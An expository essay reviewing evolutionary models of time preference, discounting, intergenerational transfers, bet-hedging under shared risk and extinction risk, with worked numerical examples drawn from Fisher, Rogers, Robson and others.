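Fisher (1930) gives a simpler case in a letter to *Nature*, *Mortality Amongst Plants and Its Bearing on Natural Selection*. Of 1,000 seeds, 100 survive to an early stage of growth, 10 to a later stage and one to a third stage. If the population is stationary, the one plant at the third stage is worth as much to future generations as 1,000 seeds, so killing it has the same effect on the species as killing all 1,000.

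In *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966), William Hamilton asked a related question about how selection acts on genes that take effect at particular ages. He concluded that, in any conceivable organism, a given effect on mortality matters at least as much to selection if it comes earlier in life. He also argued that reproductive value isn't directly relevant, because it measures the worth of an individual who has already reached a given age, while a gene that acts at that age has no effect on carriers who die before reaching it.

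In Fisher's example, the value of a single plant rises a thousandfold from seed to third stage, while the number of plants falls a thousandfold. A gene that kills 1% of the plants therefore does the same harm whichever of these stages it acts at. The harm begins to fall only after breeding starts, because carriers have then already produced some of their offspring.

Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2016), in *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence*, give Hamilton's results as formulas. An extra birth at age a raises the growth rate r by

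e^(−ra) l(a)/T,

where l(a) is the chance of surviving to age a and T is the average time between generations. This is the weight that Robson and Samuelson find, divided by a constant. A small rise in mortality at age a lowers r in proportion to all the births that remain after that age, weighted in the same way.

If 3% of adults die each year, only about 30% of those alive at 20 are still alive at 60. In a stationary population, a gene will therefore spread if it adds one birth per hundred carriers alive at 20 and removes three per hundred alive at 60. Selection can accumulate many such genes, causing the body to deteriorate with age. A non-discounting agent would make the same trade, because it raises the agent's expected number of offspring.

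Wensink and colleagues argue that the low chance of surviving to old age, the familiar explanation of ageing, is not enough to explain it. They test this by imagining that nobody dies. Births then make the population grow, and each year's newborns outnumber those of the year before. If growth is 3% a year, a birth at age 60 counts for only 31% as much as a birth at age 20, although everyone reaches 60. An immortal agent that valued births equally at all ages would have no reason to reproduce early, and more impatient types would multiply faster.

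They also show that an extra risk of death that is the same at every age lowers r by exactly that risk. It does not change the relative strength of selection at different ages, for the same reason that it did not change how much delaying a birth reduces its value to selection. They conclude that theory does not predict faster ageing wherever predators or harsh conditions kill more animals. Dańko and colleagues (2018) argue in the title of *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* that such deaths can affect ageing, and one reason is that crowding affects births.

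### How long to wait

The growth rate plus the mortality rate gives the discount for delaying a birth by one year. An animal that can delay for many years must also decide when to stop waiting. In *Why wait?* (November 2026), Tannira and Bettencourt propose one rule for such decisions in biology, economics and machine learning. The rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and to act when the two rates are equal.

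If a reward grows by the same amount every year, its percentage growth falls. The reward doubles between the first and second years but grows by only 5% between the 20th and 21st. An agent that discounts at 5% a year should therefore collect it in year 20. If the reward instead grew by 6% every year, the same agent would wait forever.

Tannira and Bettencourt apply the rule to the age at which an animal starts to breed. Many animals that start later can have more offspring per year, because they are larger. If m is the yearly number of offspring for an animal that starts at a given age, and μ is the death rate, the best starting age is the one at which

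m′/m = r + μ,

where m′ is the increase in m from waiting one more year. If young animals die at a different rate from adults, only the rate for the young belongs in this equation, since the wait is over by adulthood.

Suppose that m is proportional to the starting age, the death rate is 3% a year, and the population grows by 1% a year. The best starting age is then 25, because waiting another year raises m by 4%, which equals the death rate plus the growth rate. A non-discounting agent that allows only for death waits until 33, when another year's wait raises m by 3%. By Tannira and Bettencourt's equations, its type grows by about 0.92% a year while the early starters grow by 1%, so the ratio of its numbers to theirs halves about every 890 years. If fewer births brought population growth to zero while the death rate stayed at 3%, the best starting age would be 33.

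Ignoring population growth can make much less difference. Tannira and Bettencourt also model a human-like species in which fertility peaks at 27.2 years and the population grows by 1.8% a year. In this model, a given percentage improvement in fertility raises fitness most at 26.4 years. An agent that accounted only for death would put the best age at about 27.0.

Under the rule, an observer also cannot tell from the choice alone whether an animal stopped waiting because it discounts heavily or because the reward has stopped growing fast. Tannira and Bettencourt therefore want experiments to measure the growth of rewards separately from the risks of waiting. Their framework considers only a single agent and leaves out shared risk. They add that researchers in all the fields they review rarely model competition or conflict explicitly.

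### The cost of waiting for food

Most of animals' choices affect births only indirectly, through food, shelter or other resources. An agent that values all births equally may still have good reason to want food soon. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, call this reason a waiting cost. Food eaten today builds a larger body, which can gather more food tomorrow. An animal that waits for its food loses that extra production, even if the food is certain to arrive.

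In one model, an animal of weight w produces p(w) units of resources a year, which it can spend on growth or reproduction. Each extra unit of weight adds less production than the one before. Crowding keeps the population stationary by reducing births, so selection favors the animal with the most expected offspring over its lifetime. The best strategy is to spend everything on growth up to a certain weight, and everything on reproduction after that.

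When the death rate is constant, the discount rate that selection favors during growth is p′(w), the extra yearly production from one more unit of weight. If p(w) = 0.3√w, for example, an animal born at weight 1 should discount food at 15% a year. At weight 4, which it reaches at age seven, the rate is 7.5%. If the death rate is 3% a year, it stops growing at weight 25, at about age 27, when the return on further growth has fallen to 3%. From then on, it discounts food at 3% a year because of mortality alone. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the same stopping point for a population that may be growing, with r + μ in place of the death rate.

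The risk of death has no effect on the discount rate before maturity, because an animal that dies before it breeds leaves no offspring whether it ate early or late. After maturity, food turns directly into offspring, and an adult that dies while waiting loses the offspring it could have had. Mell and colleagues therefore find that waiting costs and mortality never add together in this model.

The discount rate that selection favors depends on how much an animal already has. An animal born at weight 4 starts life discounting at 7.5% instead of 15%. Mell and colleagues use "capital" for anything that raises production or survival, including a body, skills, tools and a house. They suggest that people in poverty tend to be less patient because they have little capital. A person without a home loses more by waiting a year for money than one who would bank it. This explanation depends on diminishing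 returns. Where extra capital does little good, selection in the model favors more patience in the young, even if the place is poor.

The animal in the example has no pure time preference, and its population isn't growing. Yet when it is young, it would choose 100 units of food now over 114 next year. Mell and colleagues point to waiting costs partly because mortality is too low to explain how impatient people are in experiments. Across the 53 countries in one survey, an average of only 0.148% of people died each year.

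## Models of many generations: how selection weighs children and later descendants

Unlike a person's body, a cleared field, a house or a store of grain can outlast its owner and pass to the owner's children. Parents can therefore consume less so that their children, or descendants they will never meet, can consume more.

### How much to leave the next generation

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, asked which preferences selection favors when families face this trade and the environment can support only a limited number of people. According to Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, each individual in the model lives for a single period and invests in its offspring. Offspring are genetically identical to their parents, so a family line keeps the same preferences.

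A simpler example has the same logic. Each adult inherits k units of seed and tools, produces 10√k units, leaves some to one child and consumes the rest. The inheritance wears out within the heir's lifetime. A family that always leaves as much as it inherits consumes 10√k − k per generation. Consumption is highest when k is 25, with each adult producing 50, leaving 25 and consuming 25. Economists call this level of saving the golden rule, because it gives the highest consumption that every generation can have.

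Suppose most families give their children's consumption half the weight of their own. They leave an extra unit only if it adds at least two units to the child's output, so they leave k = 6.25. Each adult then produces 25 and consumes 18.75. If that consumption is just enough to raise one surviving child, their numbers stay constant.

Now suppose one family weighs all generations equally and builds up its capital to the golden rule. It might consume 12.5 in the first generation, 15.4 in the second, 19.7 in the third and 25 from then on. It would have fewer than one child per adult for the first two generations and more than one after that. As its descendants multiply, the land becomes crowded and everyone produces less. When output has fallen to 8.66√k, the patient families consume 18.75 and just replace themselves, while the others consume about 14 and die out.

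Hansson and Stuart reach the same result in their model. In equilibrium, the population is the largest that the environment can sustain, and its members follow the golden rule. They act as if they were maximizing the "undiscounted sum" of utility per head in the current and all future generations, which means a discount factor of 1 between generations.

Chu and colleagues describe the same result as discounting at the population's growth rate. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013) explains why this is consistent with weighing the average member of every generation equally. If each adult has 1.25 children, a unit left to the next generation gives each child only 0.8 units. Even a parent who weighs generations this way should therefore leave the unit only if it adds at least 1.25 units of output. In a stationary population, goods are not discounted either.

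Hansson and Stuart used population growth in Europe since 1500 to estimate a discount rate between zero and a few percent a year. Collins notes that the upper end assumes preferences evolve fast enough to reflect recent growth. He adds that people in developed Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, so the model is missing something about them. Hanson (1997) recommended Hansson and Stuart's paper in *Evolved Preferences* to readers wondering whether their descendants would share their values.

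### A mother and her daughter

Rogers thought one assumption was unrealistic because human children are not copies of their parents. Relatedness is the chance, above the population average, that another individual carries a copy of the same gene. It is 1 for oneself, 1/2 for a child and 1/4 for a grandchild.

He sets three rates of exchange equal. Suppose someone can give up one unit now for x units later. At some value of x, the trade leaves the person's fitness unchanged, and selection should have made people indifferent to it, as with trades between births at different ages. If people can also borrow and lend, they will adjust their saving until the market rate is the same. He can then predict an interest rate from facts about births and relatedness.

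Rogers applies this to a mother who invests for her daughter, with the return arriving when the daughter reaches her mother's present age. The daughter will then have as many births ahead of her as the mother has now, and so the same reproductive value. He also assumes that she will be equally wealthy, so an extra unit will do as much for her survival as it would for her mother's today. Only relatedness and population growth make a difference. If T is the length of a generation, ρ the growth rate and i the interest rate, the mother breaks even when

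e^(iT) = 2e^(ρT), or i = (ln 2)/T + ρ.

In Taiwan in 1906, T was 28.9 years. With no population growth, the equation then predicts an interest rate of 2.4% a year. Rogers rounds this to about 2% and considers it close to long-run market rates. If daughters were copies of their mothers, the 2 in the equation would be a 1, and the interest rate would equal the population growth rate, as in Hansson and Stuart's model.

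In a stationary population, Rogers's formula gives a discount rate of zero, rather than 2%, for benefits that people keep for themselves, however long the delay, because relatedness to oneself is 1. A woman of 20 may still care less about her survival at 40, because she will have fewer births left by then, but an agent that valued all its births equally would do the same.

Investors often can't know who will receive a distant benefit. Rogers therefore also models a benefit that goes to the one person, either the investor or a descendant, whose receiving it would most help the investor's genes. Using birth records from 19th-century Utah, he calculates that a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 at 53% of its face value. Her discount rate is 5.9% a year over the first five years but 0.7% over the last five. For benefits more than 50 years away, people of all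 ages discount at about 2% a year, because the recipient is almost always a descendant.

Varying life expectancy between 20 and 80 years hardly changes these results. Rogers assumes no population growth, so a population with more deaths must also have more births, and the two effects nearly cancel. The changing discount rate doesn't make people reverse their plans, because the weight on a benefit depends almost entirely on the person's age when it arrives.

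### Children who inherit different amounts

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment*, accept Rogers's general approach but reject his interest rate. One difficulty is that mothers differ in age. A 20-year-old with a newborn must wait 20 years for her daughter to reach her present age, so she breaks even at 3.5% a year. A 30-year-old with a newborn breaks even at 2.3%. If the market pays 3%, the younger mother should invest nothing for her daughter, and the older one should invest more than she currently does. No single interest rate can leave both indifferent. Rogers had acknowledged that his calculation assumes some transfer takes place.

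Their own example is a species whose members live at most three years. Every newborn survives to age one. At ages one, two and three, each individual pairs with another of its age, and each couple has two offspring. Only two-year-olds have any food, one unit each. They can eat it to improve their chance of reaching age three, or give part of it to their newborns, who save it and eat it at age one. A mutant gene for giving more or less is rare at first, so nearly all its carriers mate with non-carriers, and on average one of the two offspring inherits it.

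The offspring of two-year-olds inherit food, while those of one-year-olds and three-year-olds inherit nothing and are more likely to die young. Rogers measured reproductive value by Fisher's formula, which counts all newborns as equal. In this species, that overstates the benefit of reaching age three, because offspring born then inherit nothing, so parents who used the formula would give their newborns too little.

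For instance, suppose a one-year-old that eats c units of food survives with probability 0.2 + 0.4√c, a two-year-old that eats c units survives with probability 0.8√c, and saved food grows by half in a year. Selection then favors parents who give away about 15% of their food. Parents who used Fisher's formula would give about 13%. The population grows by 28% a year.

Robson and Szentes then let two-year-olds set food aside for their one-year-old offspring to eat at age two, which is the transfer Rogers analyzed. If some of the offspring die before they can eat, the survivors get their shares. In the numerical example, each unit set aside becomes 1.5 units, but relatedness halves its value and population growth divides it by 1.28, so it is worth only 0.59 of a unit eaten today. Selection therefore favors setting nothing aside, and Rogers's condition never applies.

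The return on saved food depends on how much food improves survival at each age, so relatedness alone can't predict it. Population growth doesn't explain why the return differs from the one Rogers's equation requires. Robson and Szentes show how to remove that growth by making every age more dangerous, and saved food in the example then grows by 17% a year, whereas Rogers's equation would require it to double. The lack of saving for one-year-olds doesn't push the return up to that level either, because the amount that parents save for their newborns determines the return.

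Rogers's factor of two does hold if a bequest is the only way to help a child. Suppose that people in the earlier example of seed and tools reproduce sexually, and each couple divides its estate between two children. If one parent leaves an extra unit, each child gets half of it, but on average only one child carries that parent's gene for saving. The gene therefore gains only if an extra unit of inheritance adds more than two units to output. Selection leads to k = 6.25, the same level families reached when they gave their children half weight.

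A rare parent who saved for the golden rule would leave 25 units, while its mate left 6.25, so their children would inherit 15.6 units each. A child that also saved for the golden rule would produce 39.5, leave 25 and consume 14.5, while everyone else consumed 18.75. The golden rule therefore can't invade, and it can't resist invasion either. If everyone else leaves 25, a rare type that leaves nothing still inherits 12.5, because one of its parents left 25, and it consumes 35 while its neighbors consume 25.

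### Reproduction with and without sex

Children in this example are a public good, because a parent's gift to them uses only that parent's resources and also benefits the other parent's genes. But a parent who gives its children too little isn't necessarily impatient about its own future.

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, compare two otherwise similar species, one sexual and one asexual. Adults can use food to improve their own survival or that of their newborns. Sexual parents give half weight to the survival benefit of extra food for newborns, so they keep more for themselves than asexual parents do. But when a sexual parent chooses between food this year and food next year, the newborns it would feed are half-related to it in either year, so the factor of one half cancels out.

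The remaining effect is indirect and can make sexual parents more patient. They spend more on themselves, so they are more likely to be alive next year. Suppose that neither population is growing and that a newborn's chance of survival rises in proportion to its food. If an adult's yearly chance of survival is 80%, a unit of food this year is worth 1.25 units next year. If the chance is 85%, it is worth 1.18. Rogers had treated sexual reproduction as a cause of impatience, and this model is a counterexample.

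The paper adds that parents may find ways around the public-good problem. A lasting bond can align their interests, and repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile for both. If both parents in the earlier example agreed to leave an extra unit, each child would inherit a full extra unit, and the factor of two would disappear.

### Feeding the young

Chu and colleagues study transfers to children who are still growing. In their model, an individual divides its energy among growth, reproduction and survival, and may also give some to the young. They first find that, without transfers, selection favors a discount rate on energy that is U-shaped over a lifetime. As in Mell and colleagues' model, the rate is high in infancy and falls as growth slows. In adulthood, it equals the death rate plus the population's growth rate plus the rate at which the energy needed to produce offspring increases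 with age. That energy requirement and the death rate both rise late in life, so the discount rate rises too.

Gifts of food from adults to children make the U flatter. Suppose 80% of five-year-olds live to 25 in a stationary population, so there are 1.25 five-year-olds for every 25-year-old. If each 25-year-old gives up one unit of food, each five-year-old gets 0.8 units. A type with this custom spreads if one unit at age five is worth more than 1.25 units at age 25. If children discount food at 15% a year, that unit is worth about 16 units at age 25.

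As adults give more, extra food does less for a child. In the limit, a unit of food at age five is worth exactly 1.25 units at age 25, which only makes up for the risk of dying in between. Apart from that risk, the discount rate then equals the population's growth rate, which is typically zero. Chu and colleagues expect real species to fall short of this limit because fathers may not know which children are theirs, children can use only so much food at once, and the food already given to a child may be wasted if its parents die. The model also has only one sex, so it leaves out the halving of relatedness.

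Models of this kind give different predictions about how patience changes with age. Kageyama (2011), in *The intertemporal allocation of consumption, time preference, and life-history strategies*, also finds that people should be most patient in early adulthood, whereas Rogers predicts that young adults should be the least patient. Rogers discounts improvements in survival while Chu and colleagues discount energy, so the models don't measure the same thing.

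Robson and colleagues give a further reason for young adults to be impatient. Hunter-gatherers produce more food each year until they are about 45, so a young parent will probably have more to give next year. Extra food helps a newborn most when the parent has little to give, so the young parent prefers to have it now. For the same reason, an older parent whose output is falling prefers to have it later. In a stationary population, none of these age patterns requires pure time preference, because an agent that valued all its expected descendants equally, adjusted for their prospects, would behave the same way.

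### One descendant or all of them

Rogers's factor of one half is not a discount on the whole future. Robson and Robalino note that in a steady state an asexual individual leaves one offspring on average and a couple leaves two. Each member of a stationary sexual population therefore has two children on average, each with relatedness 1/2, so the expected number of copies of one of the parent's genes is 2 × 1/2 = 1. For grandchildren it is 4 × 1/4 = 1, and after d generations it is 2ᵈ × (1/2)ᵈ = 1. An asexual individual also has one expected copy in each generation, in a single descendant with relatedness 1.

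The weight that selection gives a distant benefit depends on how many descendants receive it in full. The table shows this weight for a benefit that arrives in 500 years (20 generations of 25 years), relative to the same benefit to the parent today.

| Benefit in 500 years | Sexual reproduction | Asexual reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| One unit to one named descendant | about one in a million | 1 |
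| One unit divided among all descendants | about one in a million | 1 |
| One unit to every descendant | 1 | 1 |

The patient family's forest might provide both kinds of benefit. Its timber is a fixed amount that the descendants must divide, so each generation of delay halves its value to the planter's genes. But if the trees also hold the soil on a slope above the houses, they protect every descendant at once. A gene that leads parents to prevent a landslide that would kill all their descendants in year 500 saves one expected copy per parent, the same number it would save by preventing the parent's own death before breeding. The comparison also holds in a growing population if we count shares of the population instead of copies.

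An agent that cared about each descendant in proportion to relatedness, whatever the date, would use the same weights as selection. It would value a great-grandchild at one eighth of itself because three births separate them, however many years those births span. Rogers's long-run rate of 2% follows from his assumption that each benefit goes to a single recipient.

Robson and Szentes later made a similar distinction in *A biological theory of social discounting* (2014), where they suppose that selection among individuals shapes private saving and selection among groups shapes collective saving. They find that private capital must return at least 2–3% more than public capital. This gap is close to the rate at which a value halves over a human generation.

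Even when a gene averages one copy per generation, the actual number varies widely by chance. If each copy leaves a Poisson-distributed number of copies in the next generation, with a mean of 1, there is only about a 9% chance that any are left after 20 generations. When some do survive, there are about 11 on average. Most parents who protected their distant descendants would therefore have protected nobody who carried the gene. Selection can still favor the gene if it has many carriers whose lines survive or die out independently, because the few successful lines make up for the rest.

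A harder problem is that family lines merge. If each descendant has two children, a family has more than a million lines of descent after twenty generations, but the valley may hold only 1,000 people. Many of those lines must lead to the same people, who also descend from the neighbors. By the time the forest protects all the patient family's descendants, it probably protects everyone else's too, so the gene for planting it may gain copies without increasing its share of the population.

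## Models of shared risk: bad years and extinction

Chance averages out over the many carriers of a gene only if it affects each of them separately. A drought or an epidemic can hit them all in the same year. Two types whose members face the same odds can therefore grow at very different rates, depending on whether the members share their risks.

### Expected growth and typical growth

In a comment on Hanson's post *Evolved Desires*, Wei Dai described an asexual creature that can either leave 100 offspring for certain or take a gamble that leaves 1 or 1,000 with equal probability. The gamble averages 500.5 offspring. If each creature's outcome were independent, a large population of gamblers would multiply by about 500 every period and soon far outnumber the cautious type.

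In Dai's version, a single toss each period decides the outcome for every creature that takes the risk. Over one bad period and one good one, the risky type multiplies by 1,000 and the cautious type by 10,000. The risky type's long-run growth per period is the geometric mean of its two outcomes, √(1 × 1,000), or about 32. The table compares the two types after ten periods, starting from one creature each.

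| | Cautious type | Risky type |
|---|---|---|
| Number after five good and five bad tosses | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Expected number | 10²⁰ | about 10²⁷ |
| Chance of being the larger type | 83% | 17% |

About 99% of the risky type's expected number comes from the one case in 1,024 in which all ten tosses go well. After the 3,000 periods in Dai's example, the risky type has less than one chance in 10⁷⁵ of being ahead, although its expected number is still far higher.

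Sinn (2003) proved a general version of this result in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*. Each period adds the logarithm of a type's growth factor to the logarithm of its population. If one type's growth factor has a higher average logarithm, its expected lead on this logarithmic scale grows in proportion to the number of periods, while chance fluctuations typically grow only with the square root of that number. The type that maximizes the expected logarithm of its number of offspring therefore comes to make up almost the whole population, with a probability approaching one.

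Individual risk carries no such penalty in a large population. John Gillespie found in the 1970s that selection against variation within a generation is inversely proportional to population size, as Schreiber (2015) recounts in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*.

A type can also benefit from a shared risk by having only some of its members take it, which biologists call bet-hedging. If 45% of them take Dai's gamble in each period, the type multiplies by about 55 in bad periods and 505 in good ones. The geometric mean is 167, compared with 100 for the cautious type.

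If the bad outcome is 0 offspring instead of 1, the geometric mean of the gamble is zero, however large the good outcome is. Sinn concludes that no amount of growth can make up for a repeated risk of extinction. A type with a 1% chance of dying out in each generation has a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations, but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 1,000 generations.

Over shorter spans, a higher geometric mean doesn't guarantee a better chance of survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. One strategy multiplied the population by 0.80 or 0.79 each generation, and another by 0.6 or 1.0. The steadier strategy has the higher geometric mean, and it survived more often for the first 30 generations. After 40 generations the more variable one was ahead,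 because only a run of good luck can keep a shrinking population alive. The differences were very small, and both strategies were heading for extinction.

The penalty for shared risk also depends on how births and deaths vary with age. Robson and Robalino describe a 2013 model by Robatto and Szentes in which individuals of every age breed and die at the same rates, and shared conditions change those rates continuously. If the population grows at 3% a year in good times and shrinks at 1% in bad times, and both are equally common, its long-run growth is 1%, the average of the two rates, so shared risk carries no penalty. Robson and Samuelson later showed that the difference between shared and individual risk generally returns once birth or death rates depend on age. Individual risk is then usually better for growth, but not always.

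### Discounting when everyone has the same bad years

Shared risk also changes which discount rates selection favors. The earlier creature has one expected birth at age one and two at age two, so its population stays constant if half of the animals survive every year. If instead 75% survive in good years and 25% in bad years, at every age, and the two kinds of year are equally common, average survival is still 50%. But the population multiplies by 1.5 in good years and 0.5 in bad years, so it shrinks by about 13% a year over the long run.

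A birth at age two is still worth half a birth at age one. Robson and Samuelson show why with an equation for the long-run growth rate,

ln λ = ln φ + E ln S̃ − ln S.

Here S̃ is the survival rate in a given year, S is its average, E is an average over years, and φ is the growth factor that the population would have if survival were always S. Changing the birth schedule changes only φ, so the schedule that is best without shared risk is still the best, and the favored discount rate is still ln φ − ln S, or 69% a year. But actual growth is now −14% and the average death rate is 69%, so the favored rate is higher than their sum, which is 55%.

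Robson and Robalino point out that the old sum still works if mortality is measured by averaging the logarithm of survival instead of survival itself, because an ordinary average understates how much shared deaths slow growth. This gives a death rate of 84%, and 84% minus 14% is about 69%.

This weakens the case for non-discounting agents in populations whose long-run growth is zero. Robson and Samuelson cite Gurven and Kaplan's observation that present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2% a year. Such growth can't have continued over most of human history, and one explanation is a saw-tooth pattern of steady growth and sudden collapse.

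Suppose a population grows by 2% a year, with 2% of people dying each year, until a collapse reduces it by 86%. If collapses happen once a century on average, long-run growth is zero. An agent that values all births equally, and allows for ordinary deaths and collapses, will give up 0.1 births now for as few as 0.1029 next year. Selection favors the trade only if it returns at least 0.1041, the same threshold as if collapses never happened. The agent therefore accepts some trades that selection disfavors, although it would choose correctly in a population that stayed constant every year.

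An agent that values its expected share of the distant population still chooses correctly. A collapse lowers its chance of surviving to reproduce later, but also shrinks the rest of the population by the same proportion, so the two effects on its share cancel.

How much impatience this could explain depends on how frequent and severe collapses are. Robson and Robalino use birth rates from the Ache, a people of Paraguay, to estimate that a human population without deaths before age 45 would grow by about 5.5% a year. Selection would then favor a discount rate of 5.5%. With ordinary mortality of 2% a year, long-run growth would be zero if a catastrophe killed half the population in 5% of years, or 97% of it in 1% of years. The rarer catastrophe adds only about one percentage point to a person's yearly risk of death but lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 points.

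They concede that this sounds suspiciously severe, and cite genetic evidence that about 99% of human ancestors died in an episode somewhat less than a million years ago. But a single loss of that size, spread over a million years, lowers growth by less than 0.001% a year, so their explanation would require thousands of such losses.

Bad years may also affect some ages more than others, as when an epidemic kills mostly the old. Robson and Samuelson find that if survival at each age varies independently, by small and similar amounts, selection favors discount rates that fall with age. If the shocks instead affect newborns differently depending on their parents' ages, the favored rates can rise with age. As in Rogers's model, neither pattern makes individuals reverse their plans.

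### Collapses that leave the competition unchanged

If a valley holds 600 patient people and 400 impatient ones, and an epidemic kills 90% of each type, 60 patient and 40 impatient people are left. Repeated epidemics like this could reduce the long-run growth of both types to zero without giving either an advantage over the other. In Robson and Samuelson's equation, the survival terms are the same for both types, so subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels them.

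A collapse can favor a type only if its members are more likely to survive it than others are. Suppose some families store grain, which lowers their growth by 1% a year but doubles their chance of surviving a famine. Their share of the population will tend to grow if famines come more often than once every 69 years on average. If storage makes survival ten times as likely, their share will tend to grow even if famines average up to 230 years apart.

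If only families with stored grain survive a famine, a single famine leaves them as the valley's whole population, provided some of them are still there when it comes. In a constant population of a million, half of whom store grain at the start, the number of storers would fall to about one after 1,400 years without a famine. A later famine would probably kill everyone.

In *Time-dependent fitness effects can drive bet-hedging populations extinct*, Libby and Ratcliff study how types that grow faster in the short term can displace bet-hedgers when the benefits of hedging take a long time to appear. King and Masel (2007) argue in *The Evolution of Bet-Hedging Adaptations to Rare Scenarios* that selection may also be too weak to prepare a population for conditions it rarely meets. A non-discounting agent might still store grain, because it can reason about a famine that its ancestors never experienced,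 but like the bet-hedgers, it would grow more slowly every year until the famine came.

### Logarithmic or linear valuation

Dai's example came from a dispute about how evolved creatures would value the success of their own lineages. In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson claims that selection favors a logarithmic valuation of current success when risk is shared. A creature with this valuation is indifferent between keeping its lineage at its current size and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it, although the gamble raises the expected size by 25%.

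Carl Shulman disagreed, arguing that for lineages competing to settle space, value should be nearly linear in the share of reachable resources, so a 1% chance of getting everything is worth as much as getting 1% for certain. He added that the main proof for logarithmic valuation assumes endless repetition, while the reachable universe is finite.

Hanson replied that a lineage would face many gambles over the next trillion years, and that its final success would be the product of all their results. He claimed that for a wide range of attitudes toward the final outcome, the implied attitude toward each gamble becomes logarithmic as the number of gambles grows. He also argued that even if creatures knew a gamble was the last, selection could not have given them a special attitude toward it, because there had been no earlier last gambles for selection to act on.

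Dai's example shows that the mathematical claim is false for a linear valuation. When the tosses are independent, the expected final number is the product of the expected numbers at each step. A creature that wants to maximize this expected number should therefore take the risky option in all 3,000 periods, and adding more periods doesn't make it more cautious.

Suppose, however, that resources limit the population to 10²⁰ creatures. The cautious type is certain to reach that limit in ten periods, while the risky type has a 17% chance. A creature that valued the final number linearly, and had to follow one option throughout, would now choose caution, because the enormous populations that made the gamble attractive can't exist. Shulman's finite universe thus gives linear creatures a reason to act more like Hanson's logarithmic ones.

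A creature with linear utility and one with logarithmic utility would still disagree about a final choice between a guaranteed 1% of all resources and a 1% chance of getting all of them. The linear creature is indifferent, while the logarithmic one takes the guaranteed 1% to avoid the risk of ending with nothing. Both options give the same expected share, and no competition follows, so selection doesn't favor either attitude.

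Dai also questioned whether selection favors any fixed utility function. If risks were shared in odd-numbered periods and individual in even-numbered ones, the winning creatures would maximize the expected logarithm of offspring in odd periods and the expected number in even ones. An investor, by contrast, has one utility function for income and uses it to decide how to treat each investment. Dai thought it made more sense to say that selection acts on strategies. Hanson answered that any risk can be split into a shared part and an individual part, and that preferences can treat the two differently.

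A single rule can cover both kinds of risk if creatures compare themselves with others. Robson and Robalino describe a 2001 model by Curry in which the winning type maximizes its own offspring relative to the average for the rest of the population. In Dai's example, once 45% of creatures take the gamble, the average number of offspring is about 55 in bad periods and 505 in good ones. A cautious creature then has 1.80 times the average in bad periods and 0.20 times in good ones, while a risky creature has 0.02 times and 1.98 times. For both, the expected multiple is exactly 1, so neither gains by switching.

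A linear valuation can therefore fit what selection favors, provided creatures value their share of the population rather than their absolute number. But the fit depends on what the rest of the population does. When everyone else is cautious, taking the gamble multiplies a rare lineage's expected share by five, yet a lineage that always takes it will almost certainly dwindle.

### Extinction risk in the discount rate

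In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish individual discounts the future at about m + M, where m is the yearly risk of dying and M is the yearly risk that humanity dies out. The model also includes a dynasty that values the utility of all its members equally. If b is the birth rate, the dynasty's size multiplies by (1 + b)(1 − m) each year for as long as humanity survives. When births exactly replace deaths, this product is 1, and the dynasty discounts the future only because of M.

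With m at 2% and M at 0.1%, an individual gives utility 100 years away a weight of 0.12, while the dynasty gives it 0.90. The dynasty's weight is higher because children can replace a member who dies, but it is still below 1 because extinction would leave nobody to have children.

Growiec and Prettner infer that, paradoxically, people who come to believe extinction is more likely will have less reason to invest in preventing it, because they will put less weight on the future. They make an exception for measures that people expect to lower the risk.

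The value of a protective measure depends on both the risk it removes and the risk that remains. Suppose each year of survival is worth one unit to an agent that does not discount the future. If the remaining risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the agent expects about 1,000 more years, so preventing a separate, one-time 1% risk is worth about 10 years. If the remaining risk is 1% a year, the agent expects about 100 more years, and the same protection is worth only about one year. In either case, preventing a one-time 2% risk is worth twice as much. The paradox therefore applies to the risk that a measure leaves in place, while a larger risk that the measure can remove gives a stronger reason to act.

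Growiec and Prettner also calculate a discount factor for a "selfish gene," (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α, with α between 0 and 1. They argue that births can't fully make up for deaths, because a death destroys a whole genome while a birth reproduces only about half of one. But this leaves out the other parent. Each child has two parents, so a gene in a constant population keeps one expected copy per generation.

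The assumption also implies that every gene loses copies while the population stays the same size, which is impossible. If α is 1/2 and m is 2%, the expected number of copies of each gene falls by about 1% a year, to 0.6% of the original number after 500 years. Apart from small losses to mutation, α should be 1, which gives the gene the same discount factor as the dynasty, 1 − M.

Even then, M belongs in an agent's calculation of expected utility but not in the discount rate that selection favors. Suppose a population stays constant until a catastrophe kills everyone, with m at 2% and M at 1%. A non-discounting agent that allows for both risks will give up 0.1 births now only for at least 0.1031 next year. But as long as the population survives, a type needs only 0.1020 births next year to keep its share, so an agent that refuses 0.1025 loses share to those that accept.

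Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, makes a related point about a population that either doubles or disappears. If everyone dies, nobody's time preference matters, so selection fits discount rates to the case in which the population survives. At a more modest extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the non-discounting agent errs only slightly, asking for 0.1021 births instead of 0.1020. An agent that cares only about its share of the population in 500 years avoids the error, because extinction before then would make early and late births equally worthless to it.

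### When extinction can select

A catastrophe that kills everyone can't favor the people who worried about it. If patient and impatient families share a valley and the patient ones fail to prevent a fire, both types die. If they succeed, both types survive, although only the patient families put effort into preventing it.

Hanson suggests in *Evolved Desires* that evolved creatures can be "terrified of global catastrophe" but only mildly concerned about car accidents. Selection could produce that terror if past disasters destroyed some lineages and spared more careful ones. Disasters that spared nobody couldn't produce it, for the reason Hanson gives about last gambles. Sinn quotes a biologist's remark that none of a living person's trillions of ancestors died before reproducing. This is true of reckless and careful people alike, so it isn't evidence of an inherited concern about extinction.

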